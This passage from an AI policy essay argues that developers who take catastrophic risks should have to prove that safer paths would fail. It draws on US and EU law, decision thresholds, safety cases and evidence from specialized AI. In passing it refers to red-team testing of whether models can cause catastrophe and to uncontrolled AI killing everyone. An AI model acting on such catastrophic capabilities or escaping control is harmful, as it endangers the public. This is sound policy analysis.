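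Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, makes a stricter proposal, addressed to the governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Only a single multinational project could train a model above a certain amount of computing power. Companies working below that limit but above a lower one would need evidence of safety before they began. Miotti objects that the voluntary safety policies of the time presumed a model safe until tests showed otherwise. The policies also let a company break its own rules if it believed a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk, which made the company the judge of its own claim of necessity.

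Miotti admits that AI experts do not know how to show that an advanced model is safe. If so, strictly requiring developers to prove safety amounts to a ban for now, and companies would soon ask for exceptions, arguing that the world cannot wait. A regulator would need some way to judge these claims of necessity. Miotti's multinational project is meant to be a safer path, and a company seeking an exception would have to explain why that project could not do the work instead.

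### What the laws require now

California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. The law also sets up a way to report critical safety incidents and extends whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature states that it intends to create more transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The law requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risks, but not to explain why they need to take them.

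New York came a little closer with the original version of its RAISE Act, which prohibited large developers from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required an independent audit every year. The final version contains neither rule, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

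The word "unreasonable" might have made safer alternatives relevant, as it does in lawsuits over badly designed products. Even then, New York would probably have borne the burden of persuasion in showing that the developer broke the law.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have imposed a safety duty. As Druzin and colleagues describe it, the bill would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm and to take reasonable care to prevent it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

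The EU's AI Act imposes duties according to risk and bans some systems outright. Druzin and colleagues note that the Act requires people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to stop it, but does not directly address the risk of extinction. Raman and colleagues quote a draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models, under which developers would state when they would not proceed because their safeguards were inadequate. Developers would not have to show that a safer project would fail.

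The AI Act does require developers to show necessity in one narrow case. Under Article 10(5), as the EU adopted it in 2024, a developer of a high-risk system may use sensitive personal data, such as records of people's health or religion, to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. The developer must also record why. The Act does not require a developer to rule out alternatives before building a model that might endanger everyone.

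### The developer as the restricted party

If a government stopped a company from training or releasing a model, the company could invoke the least-restrictive-alternative test. It might argue that publishing a model is speech, and that the government must show why disclosure or audits would not be enough. Requiring the company to prove necessity instead would turn a protection for citizens against them. Officials could also abuse this requirement by demanding impossible proof from a company they disliked and accepting weak proof from one they favored.

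This objection shows that a government must justify its rule, but the rule can still put a burden of proof on the company, as EU chemicals law and American wetlands law do. The government would first have to explain why it requires proof of necessity, perhaps by showing that disclosure alone had not reduced the danger, and the company would then have to supply that proof.

International law gives governments some room to require developers to show that safer paths would fail. Druzin and colleagues describe a weaker version of the precautionary principle, which permits restrictions under uncertainty but does not require them. They cite a trade ruling that allowed a government to base health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists. National constitutions may be a bigger obstacle. If American courts treated the release of a model as fully protected speech, a requirement to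 prove necessity might not survive strict scrutiny. In that case, a rule about how companies train models might be easier to defend than one about what they publish.

### Private projects and earlier inventions

People in a free society may generally do as they like unless someone shows a good reason to stop them. Nobody has to prove that the world needs another restaurant or novel, and many worthwhile things would fail a test of necessity. Childress and colleagues recognize a similar freedom in public health, where they observe that private groups often have more room to act than officials because they do not have to justify themselves to the whole political community.

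But they add that private groups still have moral duties. They also follow the philosopher John Stuart Mill in holding that society may step in when someone imposes a serious risk on others who have not freely agreed to it. Restaurants rarely impose such a risk, but a developer that believes its model might kill large numbers of people does, even though it is a private company spending its own money.

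The history of technology makes the objection harder to answer. A railway company in 1830 could not have proved that better canals would be inadequate, and the first sellers of electric light would have had to show that gas lighting was inadequate. Both inventions killed people, and both turned out to be useful in ways that nobody foresaw. Having to prove necessity would have been worse for them than having to prove safety, because an inventor can make a product safer but usually cannot show in advance that the world needs it. Druzin and colleagues quote a critic of AI regulation, John McGinnis, who argues that AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, whereas there is no consensus that it threatens human existence.

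There is good reason to limit the burden of showing that safer paths would fail to developers who fear, with cause, that their work might kill everyone. Few inventors have been in that position. Railway accidents killed passengers and people near the track, and engineers could learn from them.

Häggström discusses one exception, the first nuclear test in July 1945. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, had not completely ruled out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found it very unlikely, but they called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The test went ahead anyway, two months after the surrender of Germany, the rival that the project's scientists had feared would build a bomb. A burden of proving necessity would have made someone explain why the test could not wait for more calculations,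 without stopping nuclear physics. The continuing war with Japan might or might not have been a good enough answer.

Someone still has to decide which technologies are dangerous enough for the burden to apply. Weeramantry's requirement of a prima facie case is a sensible way to decide, because critics must present evidence of danger before developers have to prove anything. Critics of AI can get much of that evidence from the companies. As Wasil and colleagues note, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

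### The victims of refusal

People may also die because a regulator refuses a project. Sunstein has complained that a strong precautionary principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would not halt AI development if the chance of extinction were below 2 percent, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might save it. If Aaronson is right about the other dangers, a rule that makes developers lose whenever the evidence is balanced will sometimes block technology that would have saved people. Those victims are easy to overlook because nobody can say who would have lived.

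The objection is serious, but a necessity burden lets a developer count these victims, while an absolute limit on risk does not. The developer must still compare its plan with safer alternatives, not only with doing nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces a 10 percent chance of catastrophe this century from dangers other than the developer's AI. The developer's plan would reduce that to 4 percent but add 2 percent from AI itself, for a total of about 6 percent. A slower path would reduce the other dangers only to 5 percent but add just half a percent from AI, for a total of about 5.5 percent. The developer's plan is much better than doing nothing, but it is not necessary, because the slower path carries less total risk. If the slower path left the other dangers at 6 percent, its total would be about 6.5 percent, and the developer would meet its burden.

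Häggström warns about applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 of them. A company that pleads necessity for one model should therefore have to say how many more it expects to need.

Nobody knows such figures precisely, and in close cases the burden of proof will sometimes stop a project that should have gone ahead. That is a reason to set the standard of proof according to whether wrongly stopping a project or wrongly allowing one would be worse.

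### Work that moves elsewhere

Placing the burden of proof on only one company or country may also fail to make anyone safer. If California demanded proof that a developer could not supply, the researchers might move to Texas, or customers might switch to a less careful company in China. The danger to Californians would be the same or greater, and the state would have lost its influence over the work. Careful companies are the most likely to obey, so the rule could stop their work while less careful companies continue.

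Every safety rule for a global industry risks moving the work elsewhere. A developer that has to prove necessity can at least raise this risk, because whether the work would move is part of what it is trying to prove. If it could show that a less careful rival would release an equally powerful model within weeks, that would be strong evidence that stopping is not a safer path.

But a regulator should be wary of such comparisons. Raman and colleagues warn against judging a new model only by how much risk it adds beyond that of existing models. If each company is allowed to release something slightly more dangerous than the last release, the total risk can keep growing even though each increase looks small.

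A regulator who wrongly rejects a developer's evidence about its rivals could still make the world more dangerous, and I know of no version of the burden of proof that removes this risk. The risk would be smaller if several countries acted together. Druzin and colleagues find some support for cooperation in a 2001 case about a British nuclear plant, in which an international tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to share information about the plant's risks. Miotti suggests that one leading country could limit AI training first and then use its rules as the basis for a treaty. The United States could do this more safely than most countries because so many of the leading developers are American.

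### A burden only for those who plead necessity

A narrower rule would apply only when a developer concedes that its work carries a grave risk and pleads necessity to excuse it. Similarly, in criminal law the accused generally has to raise the necessity defense. It seems fair to require someone who asks to be excused for endangering others to support the excuse. The rule would not apply to restaurants or most inventors, because they neither concede a grave risk nor need an excuse for one.

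Some leading developers have publicly conceded the risk. Wasil and colleagues quote Altman's remark that the bad case from AI is "lights out for all of us" and cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophe for civilization. Both men argue that the work should continue.

Under this rule, AI companies would have to name the safer paths they had considered and give evidence that each would fail. A company that failed to do this could not claim necessity, and a regulator would judge its project as if a safer path existed. The company could still go ahead if it proved that the risk was acceptably low, so the burden of proving necessity would matter mainly to companies that could not prove that.

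The main problem with this rule is that it would discourage companies from discussing risk. A company whose chief executive warned of catastrophe would have to prove necessity, while a rival that dismissed the same danger as science fiction would not. Lawyers would tell executives to stop talking about risk, and the public would lose some of its best information. California's and New York's laws rely heavily on disclosure, so a rule that penalized candor would undermine them. A company could also avoid the rule by dropping its claim that the world needs its model and saying only that customers want it.

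Regulators could avoid most of this by imposing the burden whenever an independent assessment finds a grave danger, whatever the company says about the risk. New York's law could supply some of the information. Cooley reports that large developers will have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. But a company that assesses itself has a reason to find that the risk is low, so someone independent would have to check, and New York has dropped its requirement for a yearly outside audit.

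With this change, the rule is no longer much of a compromise, because it would cover every developer whose work is dangerous enough, but it is still the better rule. A company's defense would determine which alternatives it has to address. For example, a company that says it must build dangerous models to study them would have to explain why it cannot study existing ones. A company that gave no reason for taking a grave risk would fail to meet the burden of proof.

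## What evidence could show that safer paths would fail

A company that has to prove necessity needs to know how much proof is enough. Suppose it asks a regulator for permission to train a dangerous model that could help stop pandemics, and a critic replies that faster vaccine factories and better disease monitoring would stop them without it. The regulator might allow the model when these alternatives would have worked, exposing people to its risk unnecessarily, or refuse it when they are going to fail, leaving people to die in a pandemic that the model could have stopped.

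### How sure the reviewer must be

Let *p* be the probability that the safer path fails. Let L_R be the loss from allowing the risky plan when the safer path would have worked, and let L_A be the loss from refusing the plan when the safer path fails. Allowing the plan is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × L_R. Refusing it is a mistake with probability *p*, so that has an expected loss of *p* × L_A. A reviewer who wants the smaller expected loss should allow the plan only if

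*p* × L_A > (1 − *p*) × L_R,

which is the same as

*p* > L_R / (L_R + L_A).

This is the rule for confining the tuberculosis patient, with *k* equal to L_R divided by L_A.

If wrongly allowing the plan is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing it, the threshold for allowing it is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. A reviewer who is 80 percent sure that the safer path would fail should refuse, because the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from allowing the plan and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from refusing it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the same reviewer should allow the plan.

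The standard of proof depends on the ratio of the losses from the two possible mistakes, not on their size. Suppose an AI that nobody controls would kill everyone, and so would a pandemic that only the AI could have stopped. The losses are equal, so the threshold is a probability of one half, the same as in a lawsuit over an unpaid bill. A higher standard is justified only if wrongly accepting the developer's claim would be worse than wrongly rejecting it. A developer can therefore argue for a lower standard by claiming that the danger it wants to reduce is at least as bad as the danger it would create.

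The losses also have to reflect how likely each disaster is. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and the pandemic has a 1 in 100 chance, L_A is ten times L_R and the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. The reviewer should then allow the model even if the safer path would probably work. None of the three usual American standards of proof is that low, so a developer with the burden of persuasion would still have to show that the safer path was more likely than not to fail. Keeping that minimum makes some sense, because the estimate of the model's danger would come largely from the company that wants to build it.

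The formula doesn't work if extinction counts as an infinite loss. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that in an ordinary risk assessment even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity infinite. If only L_R is infinite, the threshold is 1 and no evidence could be enough. If both losses are infinite, the formula gives no answer. The reviewer therefore has to use finite losses, such as the expected number of deaths, and should write them down before she sees the evidence on alternatives. Otherwise she could choose losses that produce the answer she wants.

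The losses also depend on how long the decision lasts. Suppose wrongly refusing a model forever would be as bad as wrongly allowing it, but wrongly refusing it for a year would cause only a ninth of that loss. The threshold for allowing the model is then 0.5 if the refusal is permanent and 0.9 if it lasts a year. Chief Justice Burger made a related point about mental patients, whose doctors and relatives have continuing chances to correct a mistake. A reviewer who can look again in a year can demand strong evidence now, although a series of one-year refusals eventually does as much harm as a permanent one. A developer can use the same reasoning by asking for permission in stages, for example to train a model but not yet to release it. This would reduce L_R, the loss from wrongly allowing the model, if the company can contain it.

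### What the record would contain

The reviewer needs a written record to estimate *p*. If a hypothetical company says it must build a more capable model to design a vaccine against most strains of flu, its record might contain the following.

| Part of the record | What the company would write |
|---|---|
| Aim and time limit | A vaccine against most strains of flu, ready for human trials by 2031 |
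| Alternatives | More money for existing laboratories; a specialized protein-design program; the company's current model; anything outsiders add before a closing date |
| Comparative effectiveness | The chance that each course, including the company's own plan, produces the vaccine by 2031 |
| Added risk | The chance that each course causes a catastrophe, including through misuse |
| Last availability | The latest date on which the company could have chosen each alternative |
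| Independent reviewer | Scientists and safety researchers whom the company neither employs nor can dismiss |

The company's aim has to be specific, because almost any alternative looks inadequate compared with a promise to cure most diseases. The deadline can also decide whether an alternative counts as adequate. Ordinary laboratories might have a flu vaccine ready for trials in 2036, which is too late for the company's deadline but perhaps not for the public. The company should therefore have to defend its deadline, for instance by estimating how many people flu would kill during the five extra years.

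Nobody can list every alternative. In *Wilgus*, the government had to refute only the alternatives its challenger offered. A company that wants to build something dangerous should have to do a little more, by listing alternatives itself and then answering any that others add. An outsider who adds an alternative should offer some evidence that it might work. Suggestions made after a closing date would wait for the next review, since otherwise the developer might never finish answering them.

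Fallon objects that a restriction can pass the test by being only slightly more effective than the alternatives, so estimates of effectiveness should show how large the differences are. They should also be given as ranges. If the specialized program is estimated to have a 10 to 40 percent chance of success, rather than a flat 25 percent, the reviewer can check whether the company's plan still looks better at 40.

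Safer paths need a risk estimate too. A program that only designs proteins is unlikely to take over a data center, but somebody might use it to design a toxin. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts biological design tools among the high-risk systems that might need their own safety cases.

The dates matter because an alternative can disappear while a company is deciding, which is the problem behind the timing rule in *Bersani*. Suppose the flu company could have joined a public vaccine project in 2027 but hired most of the project's scientists instead. The project may well be hopeless by 2028, but the dates in the record would let a reviewer see that the company helped create the necessity it claims.

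### Adapting the safety case

Engineers already have a format for arguments like this, called a safety case, in which a developer sets out step by step, with evidence for each step, why its system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt it formally, in 1965. The developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker. Buhl and colleagues explain that the system is initially assumed to be unsafe, so the developer in effect bears the burden of persuasion.

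A safety case can be divided into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In one sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm even if it tries. The evidence includes test results and reports by outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave. The scope describes who may use the model and how much it can improve before the developer has to write a new safety case.

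A necessity case could have the same parts. The flu company's main claim would be that no safer path would produce the vaccine by 2031. Under that claim, the company would make a separate claim about each alternative, for example that the specialized program would fail. An argument would connect each claim to evidence. Feakins and colleagues complain that one published framework skips this step by putting evidence directly under a claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The flu company would make the same mistake if it reported that most of the specialized program's designs fail in the laboratory without explaining why the program would therefore fail. The program could still succeed, because scientists may need only one good design.

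The company would also have to argue that it had searched widely enough for safer paths, and work on safety cases offers a useful model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the "inability argument", which is meant to show that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A red team, a group of experts who play the attacker, lists the ways someone could use the system to cause disaster and turns them into test tasks. The developer then shows that the system fails those tasks even after extra training on them. Clymer and colleagues admit that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, so the developer has to argue instead that the team is good enough at finding strategies compared with the people and AI systems it imitates.

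The flu company could do much the same. It could give outside scientists money and six months to find a safer way to make the vaccine. If they found none, the company could argue that they had been at least as likely to find one as its critics. Their failure would not prove that no safer path exists, but it would be much better evidence than a list written by the company's lawyers.

Several alternatives are harder to rule out than one. Suppose the reviewer is 90 percent sure that each of five alternatives would fail, and their failures are independent. The probability that all five fail is then 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. To be 90 percent sure that all five would fail, she would have to be about 98 percent sure about each. In practice, the failures are rarely independent. All five may fail for the same reason, such as flu being an unusually difficult virus, so the probability that they all fail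 could be close to 0.9.

A critic could exploit this arithmetic by adding dozens of long shots to the list. If twenty alternatives each have an independent 2 percent chance of success, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will succeed. But nobody knows beforehand which one, so society gets that chance only if it pays for all twenty. The reviewer should compare the company's plan with a set of projects that somebody could afford.

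Clymer and colleagues suggest that, in addition to the developer's safety case, outside experts should write a "risk case" that argues against the developer. They compare this to putting the AI system on trial. The idea comes from Haddon-Cave's analysis of the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod. Feakins and colleagues object that British defense authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the original proposal was to replace safety cases with risk cases, not to use both. These objections are weaker when the question is whether a safer alternative exists. A developer has little reason to present an alternative at its best, so a reviewer would learn a lot from someone who wants the alternative to succeed.

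Feakins and colleagues also criticize most work on AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to release a finished model. They argue that a plane is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not just because it did not crash in tests. Starting late would be even worse for a necessity case, because by the time a model is ready for release, the company has already spent the money that might have paid for something safer. The company would have to begin a necessity case before training and update it when a new alternative appeared.

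A safety case can also become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic document used to rubber-stamp a decision. Buhl and colleagues report that critics say safety cases create false assurance, and that little empirical evidence exists on how well they work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A necessity case would be especially easy to write after the fact, since a company that has already chosen its plan can find something wrong with every alternative.

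Even a good document does not show that the decision-maker understands it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that people have to make these decisions too quickly, and that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent without any human understanding behind them. They would ask a decision-maker to show that she can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. She would also list what she does not understand and say whether it matters. They tried the method on a fictional robot company and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that working through it changed both the decision and the safety argument, but they have not yet tried their tests of understanding on anyone.

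An AI company claiming necessity could use its own model to write hundreds of pages in an afternoon arguing against every safer path. A reviewer with a month to decide could not check them all, so limiting the length of the record might help her more than adding material to it.

British safety law already requires companies to consider safer alternatives. Under a principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a company has to keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This is stricter than simply weighing costs against benefits, but it usually applies within one project. It might lead a developer to add another safeguard to its model, while a necessity burden would also make the developer explain why it needs that model at all.

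### General models and specialized tools

Much of the best evidence on safer paths comes from specialized AI, which does one kind of task. A developer that says the world needs a more capable general model has to explain why specialized tools would not be enough. In 2026, researchers published relevant results on hurricanes, breast cancer and proteins.

The hurricane model is a clear success for a specialized tool. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes WeatherNext, which predicts a storm's path, strength and winds. On average, its three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which is roughly a decade of ordinary progress in meteorology, according to the announcement. The developers worked with expert forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center and elsewhere, and Google DeepMind is making the model openly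 available.

Figures from the 2026 hurricane season support the claim. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through September 6 the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30 percent at five days. It only matched those forecasts on storm strength, where a tool that combines several models and corrects their known biases did best. The comparison left out two serious competitors, the main European weather model and its AI counterpart.

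Forecasters also cared about steadiness, not just accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, the DeepMind model had the smallest errors, but at first its predictions jumped around. The center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials planning an evacuation need a forecast that doesn't change direction every six hours. A record of comparative effectiveness would therefore need more than one measure, and the developer should not be the only one to choose them.

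The hurricane results show that society can get a large benefit from AI without building a general model that could also write malware. They don't show that a general model would forecast hurricanes worse, because nobody compared the two. Weather also suits specialized AI because forecasters have decades of records to learn from and find out within days whether a forecast was right. Someone designing a treatment for a rare disease has neither advantage.

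The breast cancer evidence comes from a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and they did not raise more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

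This evidence is stronger than the hurricane figures in one way, because the women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support. But the trial compared specialized AI with no AI. It supports a critic who says that existing tools can already improve medicine, and it did not test whether a more capable general model would find still more cancers. It also does not show how many lives the earlier diagnoses will save, a figure that a developer who cites cures would need for comparison.

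OpenAI's work on proteins comes closest to a direct comparison. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, shows that the company's general models can design new proteins using reasoning and code. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the laboratory results. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialized models then supplied each protein's amino-acid sequence (the order of its building blocks) and helped choose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets, with at least one success for every target.

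RFdiffusion, a specialized model, had a success rate of 19 percent in its original paper. That was a separate experiment, so the difference may partly reflect the targets and laboratory methods. GPT-6 models did much better when they redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Of 182 new sequences, 128 (70 percent) attached to their targets, but in that test the models were changing existing proteins.

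The result that best supports a developer's necessity claim comes from MotifBench, a computer test of whether a model can build a protein around a specified structure. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, a specialized model, but OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded with 43.7 percent of its designs, against RFdiffusion's 27.8 percent. General models seem to be overtaking at least one specialized model, so a critic who relied only on the laboratory figures would soon be out of date. However, nobody had yet confirmed the internal model's designs in a laboratory, and specialized models are improving too. *RFD4-Proteina*, from the Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA, also works with sugars, DNA and RNA, and anyone can download it. A fair comparison would use the best specialized model available at the time.

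The protein results show that a general model can do some of the work of a specialized one. They do not show that medicine needs the general model, because specialized models helped with the laboratory designs and already do similar work on their own. The results also provide little evidence about what may be the best option, which is for scientists to combine specialized tools with an existing general model.

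A better experiment would test that course by giving three groups of scientists the same targets, money and time. The first group would have only specialized tools, the second would also have an existing general model, and the third would have the new general model as well. If the third group did much better than the others, that would be evidence that the new model was needed. If the second group did just as well as the third, the case for building the new model would fail, even if both groups did far better than the first. The experiment should measure a result as close as possible to the stated aim, because a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a medicine.

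This design requires someone to build the new model before scientists can test it, and by then the company has already taken much of the risk. But the company can run the experiment with its last few models instead. If each one brought a large improvement, the next will probably help too. If the improvements have almost stopped, the company will need another reason to build a more dangerous model.

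### An invented example of net risk

A more effective plan can still leave people in greater danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pandemic has a 1.0 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. A company's AI plan would reduce the pandemic risk by 0.6 percentage points but add 0.5 points of risk from the AI itself. A safer path would reduce the pandemic risk by only 0.4 points but add just 0.05 points of new risk.

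| Course | Pandemic risk left | Risk added | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% |
| AI plan | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Safer path | 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.65% |

If an alternative counts only when it is equally effective, the AI plan would pass as necessary, because the safer path leaves more of the pandemic risk in place. But the AI plan reduces total risk by only 0.1 points, while the safer path reduces it by 0.35. For its plan to be better, the company would have to cut the risk its AI adds from 0.5 points to less than 0.25.

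These figures assume that the safer path works as expected. If it fails completely, the whole pandemic risk remains and the path still adds 0.05 points, for a total of 1.05 percent. If the reviewer allows the AI plan when the safer path would have worked, the total risk is 0.9 percent instead of 0.65, so L_R in the threshold formula is 0.25 points. If she refuses the plan and the safer path fails, the total is 1.05 percent instead of 0.9, so L_A is 0.15. The threshold is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.15), or 0.625, so the company should get permission only if the safer path has more than a 62.5 percent chance of failing.

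The threshold changes a good deal with the AI's risk. If the plan added 0.3 percentage points instead of 0.5, its total risk would be 0.7 percent. L_R would fall to 0.05 and L_A would rise to 0.35, so the threshold would be only 0.125. In this example, making its model safer could help the company's case more than attacking the alternative would.

The company might reply that people should do both, much as Justice Breyer wanted filters and age checks together. Whether that helps depends on how much the two courses overlap. If they address different parts of the danger, together they remove all of it and leave only the 0.55 points of danger they add, which is better than the safer path alone. But suppose the AI plan removes 60 percent of whatever danger is present. After the safer path, it would remove 0.36 of the remaining 0.6 points and add 0.5, for a total of 0.79 percent. Everyone would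 then be less safe than with the safer path alone. A company that proposes to do both should have to show how its plan would change the total danger once the safer path is in place.

### What the evidence cannot settle

The example is easy to solve because the probabilities are given. Real estimates of the risk from advanced AI can differ by a factor of a hundred, and the reviewer has little basis for choosing among them. Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether they were right, so after one season they know a lot about which models to trust, but nobody has a comparable record of predicting AI catastrophes. Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions, such as when a model will pass a certain test, but success on those questions is weak evidence that they can predict extinction. If reasonable estimates of the risk added in the example ran from 0.05 to 5 points, the reviewer could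 not tell from the evidence whether the AI plan was better than the safer path.

Rivals' behavior is also uncertain, but because it depends partly on what the reviewer decides. Suppose two companies each say that they must continue because the other will. Each may be able to prove it with the other's budgets, hiring and public statements. A reviewer who considered the applications separately might find both convincing and allow both companies to proceed, even though everyone would be safer if both stopped. Considering the applications together would expose this problem, but it would not show whether the companies would keep an agreement to stop or whether a third company would take their place. Statements of intent don't help much, because a company might promise restraint to slow its rivals down, or vow to continue in order to discourage them.

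Finally, an alternative may look bad only because nobody has paid for it. Maine did not have to pay for research into a new test in *Maine v. Taylor*, but it is more reasonable to ask a company that wants to create a danger to pay for a trial of the most promising neglected alternative. The trial might show that the idea cannot work, which would be good evidence for the company's claim. If the idea did moderately well, the reviewer would still not know what it could achieve with ten years of work and as much money as the company plans to spend on AI. The company would lose on that point if this doubt kept *p* below the threshold.
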